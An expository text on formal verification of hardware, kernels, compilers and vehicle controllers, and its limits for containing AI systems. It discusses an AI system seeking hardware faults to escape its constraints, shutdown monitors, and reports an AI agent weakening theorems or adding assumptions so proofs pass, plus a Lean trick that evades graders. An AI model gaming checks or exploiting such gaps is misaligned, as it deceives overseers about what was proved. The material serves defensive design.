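Cohn found errors in the two upper models, but none of them seemed to occur in the chips. This is partly because the manufacturers seem to have worked from different design documents, and they were already building chips when the Cambridge work began. Whether a model was correct was therefore only weak evidence of whether the chip was correct. The designers had supplied part of the block model as a diagram, and Cohn accidentally swapped the names of two lines when she translated it into logic. She then proved plausible-looking results about the wrong machine, and found the mistake only by chance inspection.

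Promotional material nevertheless advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), NASA commissioned a review from Brock and Hunt of Computational Logic, which was developing its own verified processor. Brock and Hunt accepted only the first link in the table as a formal proof, and described VIPER as "intensively simulated and informally checked".

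Charter Technologies, a small firm that had licensed VIPER technology from the ministry, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The firm went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. The chip also sold badly for reasons unrelated to the proof. MacKenzie notes that it was too slow and simple for many uses, and that customers preferred processors they knew.

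Hansard (1991) records that a minister told Parliament in May 1991 that the debate was "among theoreticians" and that nobody had found an error in VIPER's design. That may well have been true, but it did not mean the design had been proved correct, and a buyer choosing a chip for a reactor would want to know whether it had. In 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the ministry had expected to use VIPER in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s. By May 1991, none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used the chip.

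### Information that escapes through timing

Cohn listed timing problems among the things VIPER's models left out, and she thought unsuspected errors were especially likely there. Most models of instruction sets still leave out timing, which programs can use to communicate.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose two programs share one. The first fills the cache with its own data and waits. The second then loads one of two addresses, depending on a secret bit, and the new data displaces some of the first program's. When the first program reads its data again, the displaced data takes longer to read, so the program can work out which address the second one loaded and learn the bit. The programs exchange no messages, and in the model their outputs satisfy observational determinism, the requirement introduced earlier that public outputs must not depend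 on secrets.

Speculative execution makes the problem worse. Suppose a program checks that *i* is less than 16 before it reads entry *i* of a table. The check takes time, so the processor predicts that *i* will pass and starts running the instructions that follow. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards their results, leaving the registers and memory as though those instructions had never run. But the cache still holds whatever they fetched, and what they fetched may have depended on secret data beyond the end of the table. Researchers disclosed these leaks, which they named Spectre, in January 2018 and found them in processors from all the major manufacturers.

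A refinement proof would not have caught Spectre. The function α from the section on processors omits unfinished instructions and the contents of the cache, so the theorem α(tick(*c*)) = α(*c*) or step(α(*c*)) can be true of a chip that leaks data. The builders have to extend the model to describe such leaks before they can prove that the chip prevents them.

### Adding time to the models

For a small device with a published circuit, researchers can model every clock tick, as Athalye and colleagues did for their security modules. Makers of commercial processors do not publish enough detail for this. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), Gernot Heiser, Gerwin Klein and Toby Murray suggested that exact timings are unnecessary if the kernel can control what they depend on.

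Suppose programs A and B take turns on one core. The kernel gives each its own part of the shared cache. At every switch, it resets any state it cannot divide, such as the record of past guesses that guides speculation. It also makes every switch take the same amount of time, long enough for the slowest case. Now compare two runs that differ only in A's secrets. The time each of B's steps takes is some unknown function of B's part of the cache and the undivided state. When B's turn begins, these and the clock are the same in both runs, so B's first step takes equally long in both and leaves B in the same state. By induction, the same is true of every later step, so A's secrets affect neither B's state nor its timing.

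In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Scott Buckley, Robert Sison and colleagues formalised this method so that builders can connect it to seL4's existing confidentiality proofs. The formalisation still assumes that the list of relevant hardware state is complete and that the reset clears all of this state. Many processors have no instruction that does this, though researchers have added one to an open-source RISC-V core. Dividing the cache also does not prevent programs on different cores from slowing each other down by competing for access to memory.

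To deal with speculative execution, Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed contracts between hardware and software in 2021. A contract lists what an observer might learn from each instruction, such as the addresses it loads, including loads made after the processor guesses wrong. The chip's designers have to show that the chip reveals nothing else, and the programmers have to show that nothing on the list depends on a secret. The two groups can work separately. If the circuit design isn't public, outsiders can test the designers' claim but not prove it.

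### Memory that changes without a store

A cosmic ray, like the disk controller in the section on processors, can change memory without a store instruction. Suppose the memory program has 150 units in use, so its register contains 10010110. If the first bit flips, the register reads 00010110, which is 22. The corrected check, *n* ≤ 200 − *u*, now allows a request for 178 more units, and the program ends up with 328.

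Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word so that it can repair one wrong bit and usually detect two. Builders can also include hardware faults in the model. For example, the program could keep three copies of *u* in memory and replace them all with the majority value before each check. They can then prove that the limit holds even if any one copy changes between checks. The theorem still assumes that the hardware will change at most one copy between checks, but this is much easier to believe than that memory never changes by itself.

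Some faults depend on what the program does. In 2014 researchers showed that, on many memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A program that never writes outside its own memory might still change data stored elsewhere. Builders can defend against this by refreshing the memory more often, using error correction, or leaving empty rows between programs. They should also count the errors that the memory corrects, because a sudden rise is a warning sign.

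### Unproved code at the edges

Most verified systems contain some unverified code, for example to load files or pass messages to the network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, University of Washington, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

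None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the thin layer of code between the proved part and the operating system, which relied on false assumptions such as "this function delivers the whole message". The rest were in the specifications and verification tools, and some of these bugs could invalidate the guarantee.

The seL4 kernel's record shows the same pattern, and so do the tests of CompCert. A proof seems to work very well on the code it covers, so builders should spend their testing time elsewhere. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a testing toolkit aimed at the interfaces, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. (These were research prototypes, so commercial systems may have fewer bugs of this kind, or more code for them to hide in.)

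Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, of the seL4 team, what they still test. Klein's list includes the code that the proofs assume is correct, configurations without a proof, speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to find out whether the behaviour they specified is what they wanted.

Devices outside a proved circuit, such as the memory that Lööw and colleagues attached to Silver, need testing for the same reason.

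### The arithmetic of redundancy

Engineers have long dealt with unreliable parts by duplicating them. Omohundro mentions the Univac I, an early vacuum-tube computer that performed every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. A mismatch between two units reveals a fault but doesn't show which unit is wrong. With three units, the machine can take a majority vote.

Suppose each of three units fails with probability *p* during a run, and the failures are independent. The vote goes wrong if exactly two units fail, which has probability 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*), or if all three do, which has probability *p*<sup>3</sup>. The total is

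3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>.

With *p* = 0.0001, this is about 3 in 100 million, more than 3,000 times better than a single unit.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a power surge, makes all three units fail together with probability one in a million. The total probability of a wrong vote is then about 1.03 in a million, and the shared cause accounts for 97% of it. A wrong result is now only about 100 times less likely with three units than with one. Adding two more units would cut the probability of a wrong vote from independent failures to about 1 in 100 billion, but lower the total by only 3%. Halving the probability of the shared cause would lower the total by about 49%.

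A design error is also a shared cause of failure. MacKenzie points out that installing a system in triplicate does not protect against a flaw that all three copies contain. VIPER's developers had two companies make the chip by different processes, so that users could run both versions and compare their outputs. The comparison can catch manufacturing mistakes but not a mistake in the common design, because both chips would then give the same wrong answer.

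### When a program searches for the exceptions

All these figures are based on the assumption that failures are accidental. Engineers measured or estimated the 0.0001 frequency while the units did ordinary work, so it is how often the machine departs from its model when nothing is trying to make it do so.

Suppose a processor gives a wrong answer for just one pair of 64-bit numbers. With random inputs, the chance of hitting that pair in one calculation is 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>, and no engineer would worry about it. But a program that can work out the pair can trigger the error on its first attempt. Paulson compares computers to a car that drives perfectly but might blow up if exactly 26 leaves drifted under it. An ordinary driver would probably never discover this, but someone who wanted to blow up the car could put 26 leaves under it.

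A program can cause a hardware fault by repeating an action many times, even without insight into the hardware. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fault each time, performing it a million times will cause at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63%.

Omohundro worried about systems with a motive to seek out states in which the model is wrong. He expected such a system to push its hardware away from the conditions under which the usual probabilities apply. The proof is still valid, but the probability that the machine departs from its model now depends on the program's goals and capabilities, so a failure rate measured on other programs no longer estimates it.

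A search can exploit physical effects missing from a hardware model without having a motive to do so. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design an FPGA circuit that could tell two tones apart. He tested each candidate on the real chip and kept the best ones. The final circuit worked, but some of the cells it needed had no connection to its output. They seem to have influenced the rest of the circuit through physical effects that a digital model of the chip leaves out. The procedure selected circuits only by their score, so it could keep ones that relied on such effects.

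### Goals that do not oppose the constraint

One of the two remedies Omohundro proposed is to choose the system's goals so that it "wants" to obey its constraints, while still proving that it obeys them. If this works, the system won't be searching for the one pair of numbers that triggers a hardware error, so the measured failure rates become relevant again.

A system has more reason to violate some constraints than others. Once its task is finished, it has little reason to resist shutdown, but a limit on resources conflicts with nearly every goal, including harmless ones like finding a proof. The designers could count any violation as failure, but the system might not classify violations as they do, especially in states where the model is wrong.

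Builders also cannot measure how well they have given the system suitable goals. They can observe a neural network's behaviour in tests but cannot directly read its preferences, and a few years without an attempt to break the constraint would not show what the system would do if it noticed an opportunity. It therefore makes sense to treat suitable goals as a way to reduce attempts, and to leave them out of the theorem's premises. Suitable goals also do not help against an outsider who wants the constraint broken.

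### Shutting down outside tight bounds

The other remedy is the automatic shutdown that Omohundro included in his preferred design. Engineers know the ranges of temperature, voltage and clock speed within which a chip behaves as its model predicts, so they can stop the machine when a sensor reading falls outside them. They can also stop it when two duplicate units disagree, or when the memory corrects more errors than usual. This keeps the machine in the "normal circumstances" that Barwise's defence of modelling requires, and it works regardless of the program's goals, as long as the program cannot alter the sensors or the switch.

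Tight bounds cause some mistaken shutdowns. If a machine reads each of its 20 sensors every second, and each reading has a one-in-a-billion chance of being falsely out of range, the machine will shut down by mistake about 0.6 times a year. That is tolerable for a machine that looks for proofs. Looser bounds would cause fewer interruptions, but they would also give a program more room to move conditions towards the edge.

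The remedy fails when the machine departs from the model in a way that no sensor detects. For example, a program can read a secret through the cache, or use the one pair of numbers for which a circuit gives the wrong result, while temperature and voltage stay normal. The remedy can also be too slow, because a flipped bit can take effect at the next instruction, while the toy machine needed up to 10 steps to respond to its stop line. For a confined computer, this delay may be harmless if the outputs wait in a buffer until the sensors have been checked. Halting is a much less obvious choice for a moving machine, where a runtime monitor has to switch to some safe action instead.

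The fallback also needs its own proof. VIPER was designed to stop when it detected an error, and it had a time-out in case its memory failed to respond. Cohn explains that the top-level specification did not mention the time-out, so no proof against that specification could show that it worked. Her analysis of the block model assumed that the time-out never happened. Builders who rely on a shutdown mechanism have to prove that it works when the normal assumptions are false.

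## Estimating the work and keeping the proof current

Builders who follow Omohundro's plan have to do proof work at the start, and again whenever they change the program or the hardware. For a long time, the best evidence about how much work this takes came from a few large projects.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

Trustworthy Systems counts 200,000 lines of proof for seL4's 7,500 verified lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and that proving the C code meets its specification took about 20.

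About 9 of those 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, so Klein and colleagues expected that a team verifying another kernel the same way would need only about 6 person-years. They put the total cost at $362 per line of code, and the cost of a repeat at $127 per line. At the lower rate, a 1,000-line supervisor for the seL4 partition described earlier would cost about $127,000. This estimate is rough because the cost depends heavily on a program's invariants. In the larger of seL4's two refinement proofs, which took 8 person-years, invariants accounted for 80% of the effort.

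The isolation theorems took much less work, because the team only had to prove them about the abstract specification. Integrity took 7.4 person-months and confidentiality took 40.7. Connecting the C code to the machine code took about two more person-years.

*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that CompCert, a smaller project, took 50,000 lines of Coq and 4 person-years. A compiler is probably easier to verify than a kernel because its passes run one after another, so each can have its own proof. In a kernel, any call can disturb data that other calls rely on.

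### What a change costs

Suppose a kernel has 50 operations and 100 invariants. Its builders must prove that every operation preserves every invariant, which makes 5,000 cases. A new operation adds 100 cases, and a new invariant adds 50. Rewriting one operation affects only its 100 cases. But each case may assume that all the invariants held beforehand, so changing one invariant can mean revisiting thousands of cases.

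Klein and colleagues' experience with seL4 fits this pattern:

| Change | Size of the change | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | a day's work | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines several existing ones | a day's work | about a week |
| Faster route for common messages | a large optimisation | 5 person-months |
| New scheduler design | almost every use of the scheduler | 9 person-months |
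| Single-use capabilities for replying to messages | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces | several person-months' work | 1.5–2 person-years |

The reply capabilities took a lot of proof work for their size because the kernel creates and deletes them while it handles a message. Before they were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on this.

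The new scheduler matters for shutdown because a supervisor cannot stop an AI program while the kernel is busy. The first analysis of seL4 found delays of around one second. After the kernel team changed the scheduler and several other parts, the calculated limit on the delay before the kernel handles an interrupt was 481 microseconds. Some of these changes still had no proof in 2014. The timing analysis also had to be redone for newer hardware, and Sillitoe (2026) describes a recent effort to do this.

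Moving to another processor family is a large change too. In *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), Heiser estimated that verifying seL4 for 64-bit Arm would still take specialists "a few person-years", although Trustworthy Systems had already verified it for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V.

Sometimes a team decides that an improvement is not worth a new proof. In 2014, seL4's verified route for common messages took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. But Klein and colleagues note that verification removes the need to fix implementation bugs, a frequent reason for changing code.

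Retraining an AI model that runs behind a guard or in a partition adds none of this work, which is needed only when developers change the guard, the kernel or the hardware.

### A compiler in 34 days

AI systems have greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built a verified compiler called Axon under Rinard's supervision. The agent wrote all 38,188 lines of Lean in 34 days, including the proofs, the definition of the source language and the model of the processor. Rinard compares this with the first version of CompCert, which had about 38,000 lines and took roughly two person-years.

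The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because CompCert compiles most of C, while Axon's source language is a simple Fortran-like language in which programmers cannot define procedures. Rinard adds that the agent's training data almost certainly included earlier verified compilers. Programs compiled with Axon take on average 2.18 times as long to run as those from an ordinary optimising Fortran compiler. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports a smaller result of the same kind, in which ten agents built a small verified language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean.

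Axon's design also makes some later changes easy. Each of its optimisation passes, which rewrite a program to make it faster, produces a certificate, a list of claims about how the new version relates to the old one. A checker of about 1,000 lines, with a proof of about 4,500 lines, tests the certificate, and the compiler discards any optimisation that the checker rejects. The passes themselves have no correctness proofs, so when the agent thought of a better way to assign variables to registers, it rewrote that pass within minutes without changing any proof. Some programs then ran up to 1.85 times as fast.

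This applies the idea of a guard to a compiler, but it makes compilation slow. The worst benchmark takes 103 seconds to compile with optimisation and about one second without it.

### From application code to a chip design

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports a more ambitious project. Hickey, a formal-methods specialist who used to teach at Caltech, directed five AI agents for five weeks. The agents ran on Claude models through consumer subscriptions. They worked mainly on number theory, but in the last seven days they also built a compiler for a small language, a simple multitasking system and a chip design with a RISC-V processor. Hickey did not review any of the proofs. On 10 August 2026 he submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures many people's small chip designs together.

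The links between these layers differ in strength. Lean's proof kernel, the small core of its checker, checks the step from the specifications to the design files that the agents generated in Lean. For the later links, Hickey relied on equivalence checks in Yosys, a circuit-design tool. These checks search for an input on which two circuits behave differently. A complete search that finds none shows that the circuits are equivalent, provided Yosys and its solver work correctly, so both belong to the trusted base. Hickey says that no public tool could bring Verilog in general into Lean, where the proof kernel could have checked these links too.

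The first submitted design had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Of these, 288 came from Lean files that the proof kernel had checked, and the agents wrote the Verilog for the other 614 directly. Hickey's map of the revised layout shows that the checked parts are arithmetic units and the circuits that pass data to them, while the RISC-V core is in the part that the agents wrote directly. The revised design has 1,468 flip-flops, but Hickey gives no new percentage because he has not repeated the analysis that traced where they came from.

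Nobody has tested the physical chip, because Tiny Tapeout does not expect to deliver it until May 2027.

Hickey argues that verification, once an extra cost, now makes it possible to use AI agents on this scale, since one person can direct them without reading their proofs. He has no reliable figure for the saving. During the project he calculated a ratio for the cost of verification, then withdrew it the same day because a second run changed it by a factor of 52. One of his three runs fell within the range he had claimed to avoid, 10 to 100 times the ordinary cost. He also cannot work out a cost per theorem from subscription prices.

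The project also took a lot of his own time. In just under five days at the end, he spent about 37 hours on it, or nearly eight hours a day.

All these figures are self-reported. The code and proofs have been public since 16 August 2026, so others can check them, but no reply or independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The project is good evidence that one expert can now attempt work that used to need a team, but much weaker evidence of how much effort verification would take anyone else.

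### Success rates on fixed tasks

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often AI systems fail. Three especially relevant ones are *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). All three gave the AI system the specification or theorem to prove.

| Source | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | write and verify the code for 43 multi-file Lean projects | 27 projects fully solved (63%) |
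| Breen and colleagues | complete the proofs for 782 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier | 725 verified (92.7%) |
| *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* | prove 660 existing theorems about seL4 again | 341 proved (51.7%) |

Ye and colleagues count a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it. The projects contain 2,705 specifications in total. Ten projects remained unsolved by all the agents they tested. The failures were concentrated in requirements that span several modules, where agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of building shared lemmas. Invariants that span a whole system were also the part of seL4 that took the most work. When the agents could choose their own implementation, they sometimes wrote simpler code that was easier to verify, but on harder projects their rewrites broke proofs in other files.

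An earlier system proved 27% of a different sample of seL4 theorems, so progress has probably been fast, though the two figures are not directly comparable. The seL4 proofs are also public, so a model may have seen some of them during training. Even so, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes an seL4 theorem that two reasoning models failed to prove after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant.

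These benchmarks use fixed versions of the code, so they do not measure how well an AI system keeps a proof up to date. *PROMISE* (2026) points out that real projects require this because their code keeps changing.

### Accepting a proof from an untrusted AI

A proof finder that succeeds only 50% of the time is still useful because a small checker rejects the faulty proofs, so failures only add time. That success rate would be unacceptable for a program that nobody could check. A correct proof is as good from an untrusted AI as from a careful mathematician.

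Builders do need to make sure that the AI has proved the right statement. Rinard's agent sometimes responded to a difficult proof by weakening the theorem or adding assumptions to it. The checker would accept a proof of the weaker theorem, because that theorem is true. *CAPRI* (2026), which studies how AI repairs broken proofs in Isabelle, includes an extreme test of its safeguards that replaces the theorem with the statement "True". Isabelle accepts this, so a separate check has to detect the change.

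Ye and colleagues guard against such substitutions with a grader that takes only the parts the agent was allowed to write and inserts them into a fresh copy of the project, so the agent cannot alter a specification. The grader also rejects any proof that depends on an axiom outside an approved list.

Another trick, which is harder to catch, uses a Lean feature that lets a programmer attach separate executable code to a function. A proof then covers the function's mathematical definition while the computer runs the attached code. The grader looks for this with fixed rules and a second language model, but the language model may make mistakes, so it is safer to forbid the feature.

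### Writing and reading specifications

The seL4 team spent about four person-months writing the abstract specification, less than 2% of the work on the kernel and its correctness proof. If AI systems wrote the code and the proofs without human work, those four person-months would be most of the work left for people. The time needed to read the specification would also matter more, since nobody would be studying it line by line to write a proof.

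Klein and colleagues' experience suggests that such study is valuable. The first refinement proof led them to make about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the more detailed one below it. About half of these changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design. If an agent does the proof, somebody has to make sure it reports such problems instead of working around them. Hickey therefore does not let the agents that search for proofs change the statements they are proving.

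Rinard's case shows how little reading may happen in practice. The agent wrote the definition of Axon's source language, about 200 lines, and the model of the processor, about 500. Rinard looked through both and found them broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously. The processor model has at least one known error, which is that it rounds twice in a combined multiply-and-add instruction, while the real processor rounds only once. So the theorem can be true of the model even when the real processor computes a slightly different number.

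Testing also found that the compiler was storing values in a register that macOS reserves for its own use. The processor model describes only the hardware, so a proof based on it could easily have missed this bug.

One way to make specifications easier to read is to have the AI prove simple consequences of them. Hickey calls these certificates, though they are different from the ones in Axon. If *S* is the full specification and *S*′ is a simpler statement, the proof checker confirms that

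*S* ⇒ *S*′.

For the earlier memory program, *S*′ might be "if 150 units are in use, a request for 150 more is refused". This is an ordinary test case stated as a theorem, and an engineer can understand it without reading the whole specification. If no one can prove a consequence that the engineer expected, the specification may be wrong. But a specification can have every consequence the engineer thought to check and still omit something important.

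AI systems can also look for mistakes in the specification itself. Ye and colleagues allow an agent to prove that no program could satisfy a specification, and such proofs revealed errors human reviewers had missed. Suppose the builders require a machine to halt within 10 steps of a stop signal, but also to finish every job in its queue first. If the queue can contain more than 10 steps of work, no program can meet both requirements, and an agent could prove this.

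This method does not detect a specification that is too weak, such as the earlier shutdown constraint, which a machine with no off switch could satisfy. Builders can ask an AI system to look for absurd programs that meet a specification, but a person still has to decide which programs are absurd.

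## Extending the proof to systems that act in the physical world

The toy machine met its shutdown constraint by carrying out no more instructions. If the program driving a vehicle stops this way while the vehicle is moving at 20 metres per second, the vehicle keeps rolling. To prove where it will end up, builders have to add equations of motion, sensor errors and the movements of anyone nearby to the formal model.

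### Proving that a vehicle can stop

Suppose a vehicle is heading straight for a wall. Let *d* be its distance from the wall and *v* its speed. Two differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes, describe the motion:

*d*′ = −*v* and *v*′ = *a*.

Here *a* is the acceleration the program has chosen. The brakes can slow the vehicle by *B* = 5 m/s every second, the engine can speed it up by *A* = 2 m/s every second, and the program chooses again at least every *T* = 0.1 seconds. The constraint is that *d* never falls below 0.

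A braking vehicle takes *v*/*B* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, so it travels *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*B*. At 20 m/s that is 40 metres. But a program that waits until the wall is 40 metres away may brake too late, because it might check at 40.1 metres and then accelerate until the next check. In that tenth of a second the vehicle covers *vT* + *AT*<sup>2</sup>/2 = 2.01 metres and reaches *v* + *AT* = 20.2 m/s. It then needs 40.8 metres to stop, which makes 42.8 metres in total. Multiplying out (*v* + *AT*)<sup>2</sup>/2*B* and adding the distance covered before braking gives the general rule. The program may accelerate only if

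*d* ≥ *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*B* + (*A*/*B* + 1)(*AT*<sup>2</sup>/2 + *Tv*),

and otherwise it must brake.

The invariant for the proof is *d* ≥ *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*B*, meaning the vehicle can still stop in time. It has to hold at every instant, not only at the checks, because the vehicle moves continuously. While the vehicle brakes, the margin *d* − *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*B* changes at the rate −*v* + *v* = 0, so the invariant continues to hold. While the vehicle accelerates, the rule guarantees enough distance for a full period *T*. At any earlier moment the vehicle has travelled less far and is moving more slowly, so the invariant holds then too. Since *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*B* is never negative, *d* never falls below 0.

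The braking proof used only a rate of change and did not require solving the equations. This is useful for more complicated motion, where the equations often have no convenient solution. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) describes how André Platzer and colleagues developed this kind of induction for continuous motion. Researchers have used the group's proof tool, KeYmaera, to prove that controllers avoid collisions in models of cars, trains and aircraft.

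### The same vehicle on a wet road

Suppose that rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s every second. The theorem is still true of the model, in which *B* is 5. The real vehicle, 42.8 metres from the wall, accelerates for a tenth of a second as the rule allows and then brakes. It would need 83.6 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

Builders can prevent this by using the wet-road figure in the model, and they can allow for sensor errors and moving people in the same way. Each allowance lengthens the distance the vehicle must have in front of it before it may accelerate at 20 m/s:

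| What the model allows for, each row adding to the last | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| exact sensors and a fixed wall | 42.8 m |
| a speed reading up to 0.5 m/s too low | 44.9 m |
| a distance reading up to 1 m too high | 45.9 m |
| a person in place of the wall, approaching at up to 2 m/s | 54.4 m |
| brakes at half strength | 105.5 m |

The constraint also has to change for a person, who can walk into a vehicle that has already stopped. No program can prevent that, so the builders can prove only that the vehicle is not moving when it and the person touch. The table applies only if the sensors detect the person from far enough away, which the builders of the earlier car could not rely on in city traffic.

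The last row is about two and a half times the first, and most of the increase allows for rain, which is usually absent. An appealing alternative is to keep the optimistic model and have the vehicle detect when it is wrong.

### Deriving a monitor from the proof

A runtime monitor compares the real system with its formal model during operation. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to generate a monitor from a model that already has a safety proof.

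ModelPlex checks whether the model has a run that leads from the previous sensor readings, *d* and *v*, to the new ones, *d*<sup>+</sup> and *v*<sup>+</sup>. A monitor that only checked *d* ≥ 0 or the invariant would raise the alarm too late, because the vehicle would already have hit the wall in the first case and be unable to stop in time in the second.

As it stands, a computer cannot settle this quickly, since it involves a loop, free choices and differential equations. So ModelPlex states "the model has such a run" as a theorem and starts to prove it for all readings at once. The proof cannot succeed, because some readings do not fit the model. But along the way the prover replaces the loop by a single pass, solves the equations and discards every condition that always holds. Only arithmetic remains. For the vehicle, with *t* as the time since the last check, it would be roughly this:

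- 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T*;
- *a* = −*B*, or else −*B* ≤ *a* ≤ *A* and the distance rule held for *d* and *v*;
- *v*<sup>+</sup> = *v* + *at*, and *v*<sup>+</sup> ≥ 0;
- *d*<sup>+</sup> = *d* − *vt* − *at*<sup>2</sup>/2.

These are the conditions the prover could not establish in advance, and the monitor checks them with actual numbers while the vehicle drives. When they hold, the last step was one that the model allows. By induction, if every step passes, the safety theorem covers the whole journey so far. (No real sensor would satisfy the two exact equations, so builders first put the expected errors into the model, and the monitor then accepts a range.)

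ModelPlex can also check the program's command before it reaches the brakes or the engine. This check, called a controller monitor, works like the guards around learned models, but its rule comes from a proof about motion. It lets builders use a neural network to drive. Mitsch and Platzer automatically generated controller monitors for a water tank, a cruise control, a speed-limit system and a ground robot, each in less than 25 seconds. The largest monitor has 163 arithmetic and logical operations, few enough for a small processor to evaluate it many times a second.

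In a simulated test, a program set a water tank's flow every two seconds and had to keep the tank from overflowing. At 4 seconds, it commanded more inflow than the tank had room for, and the controller monitor substituted a command that drained the tank. From 12 to 14 seconds, the simulation added a small inflow that was not in the model. The program's commands were all legal, so the controller monitor did not flag them, but a comparison of successive water levels revealed the discrepancy at the next check. Draining then kept the tank from overflowing because the extra inflow was small.

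The same method works less well on the wet road. A tenth of a second after the brakes go on, the model predicts a speed of 19.7 m/s, but the vehicle is travelling at 19.95 m/s. A good speed sensor would detect the difference at once. But the fallback is to brake, which the vehicle is already doing, and it needs almost 80 metres to stop and has only 38.8 left.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore promise safety only if builders can bound how far the real motion departs from the model. Given such a bound, a third monitor predicts whether the current command could break the invariant before the next check, assuming the worst departure the bound allows. If it could, the monitor switches to the fallback early. This handles a brief disturbance, but the prediction covers only a single period, so the model still needs the wet-road figure to account for brakes that stay weak for eight seconds. Without any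 bound, sensor readings cannot rule out that something dangerous happened between them.

### From the monitor to machine code

ModelPlex formulas are about exact real numbers. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that this makes them correct as mathematics, but that a real controller cannot execute them directly without error. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that carries the safety proof from the equations of motion to machine code.

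Bohrer and colleagues' software stores every quantity as a pair of 32-bit whole numbers, a lower and an upper bound, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the distance is between 42 and 43 metres and the rule requires 42.8, the result is unknown, and the controller treats it as a failure and uses the fallback. They proved that whenever this arithmetic gives "true", the statement about real numbers is also true. The CakeML compiler, which also compiled the word-count program for Silver, turns the controller into machine code for ordinary Arm or Intel-type processors.

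The resulting theorem is that the machine stays in a safe state as long as the monitors report no violation, the sensors and motors behave as specified, and the controller does not run out of memory. Running out of memory is more serious here than it was for the word counter, because a robot may keep moving after its controller has quit. The trusted base includes two proof assistants, some hand translation between them, an arithmetic solver, and the sensor and motor drivers. Builders must also trust that the unverified driving program cannot write to the monitor's memory, which a seL4 partition could guarantee.

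Bohrer and colleagues tested a small commercial robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s, which drove towards an obstacle from 75 cm away. They used one correct driving program and another that deliberately jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The controller monitor overrode the second program, switching the robot to its fallback about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved closer, and followed when it moved away. In simulations with a malicious obstacle or badly disturbed sensors, the monitors detected that the surroundings no longer fitted the model. The robot could still try to stop after that, but the safety proof no longer applied.

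The theorem assumes exact sensor readings, but the robot's laser could be off by 3 cm, so the experimenters added a safety margin by hand. The laser also covered only a 25-degree cone and detected about 94% of obstacles. The monitor cannot compensate for the other 6%, because it tests whether the measured distance is large enough for the rest of the period, and this test can pass wrongly when a missed obstacle makes the reading too large. In general, a monitor of this kind can detect an illegal command, a late check, or a measured motion that the model rules out, but not an obstacle the sensors miss or a wet road before a vehicle brakes on it.

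### Guaranteed safe AI

Everything in the vehicle's model is a length, a speed or a time. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed the same arrangement for AI systems that affect much more than that. Their co-authors include Omohundro and Tegmark, as well as Russell, Seshia and Wing, whose work appears in earlier sections. The framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
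- a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model.

The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or even an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. A bound suits physical systems better than a proof that violations never happen, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include uncertainty about the model itself. If a proof covers *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. The vehicle's program makes 36,000 checks in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for an hour's driving is only 96.5%. To reach 99.99%, the builders would need measurements that support an ε of about one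 in 360 million.

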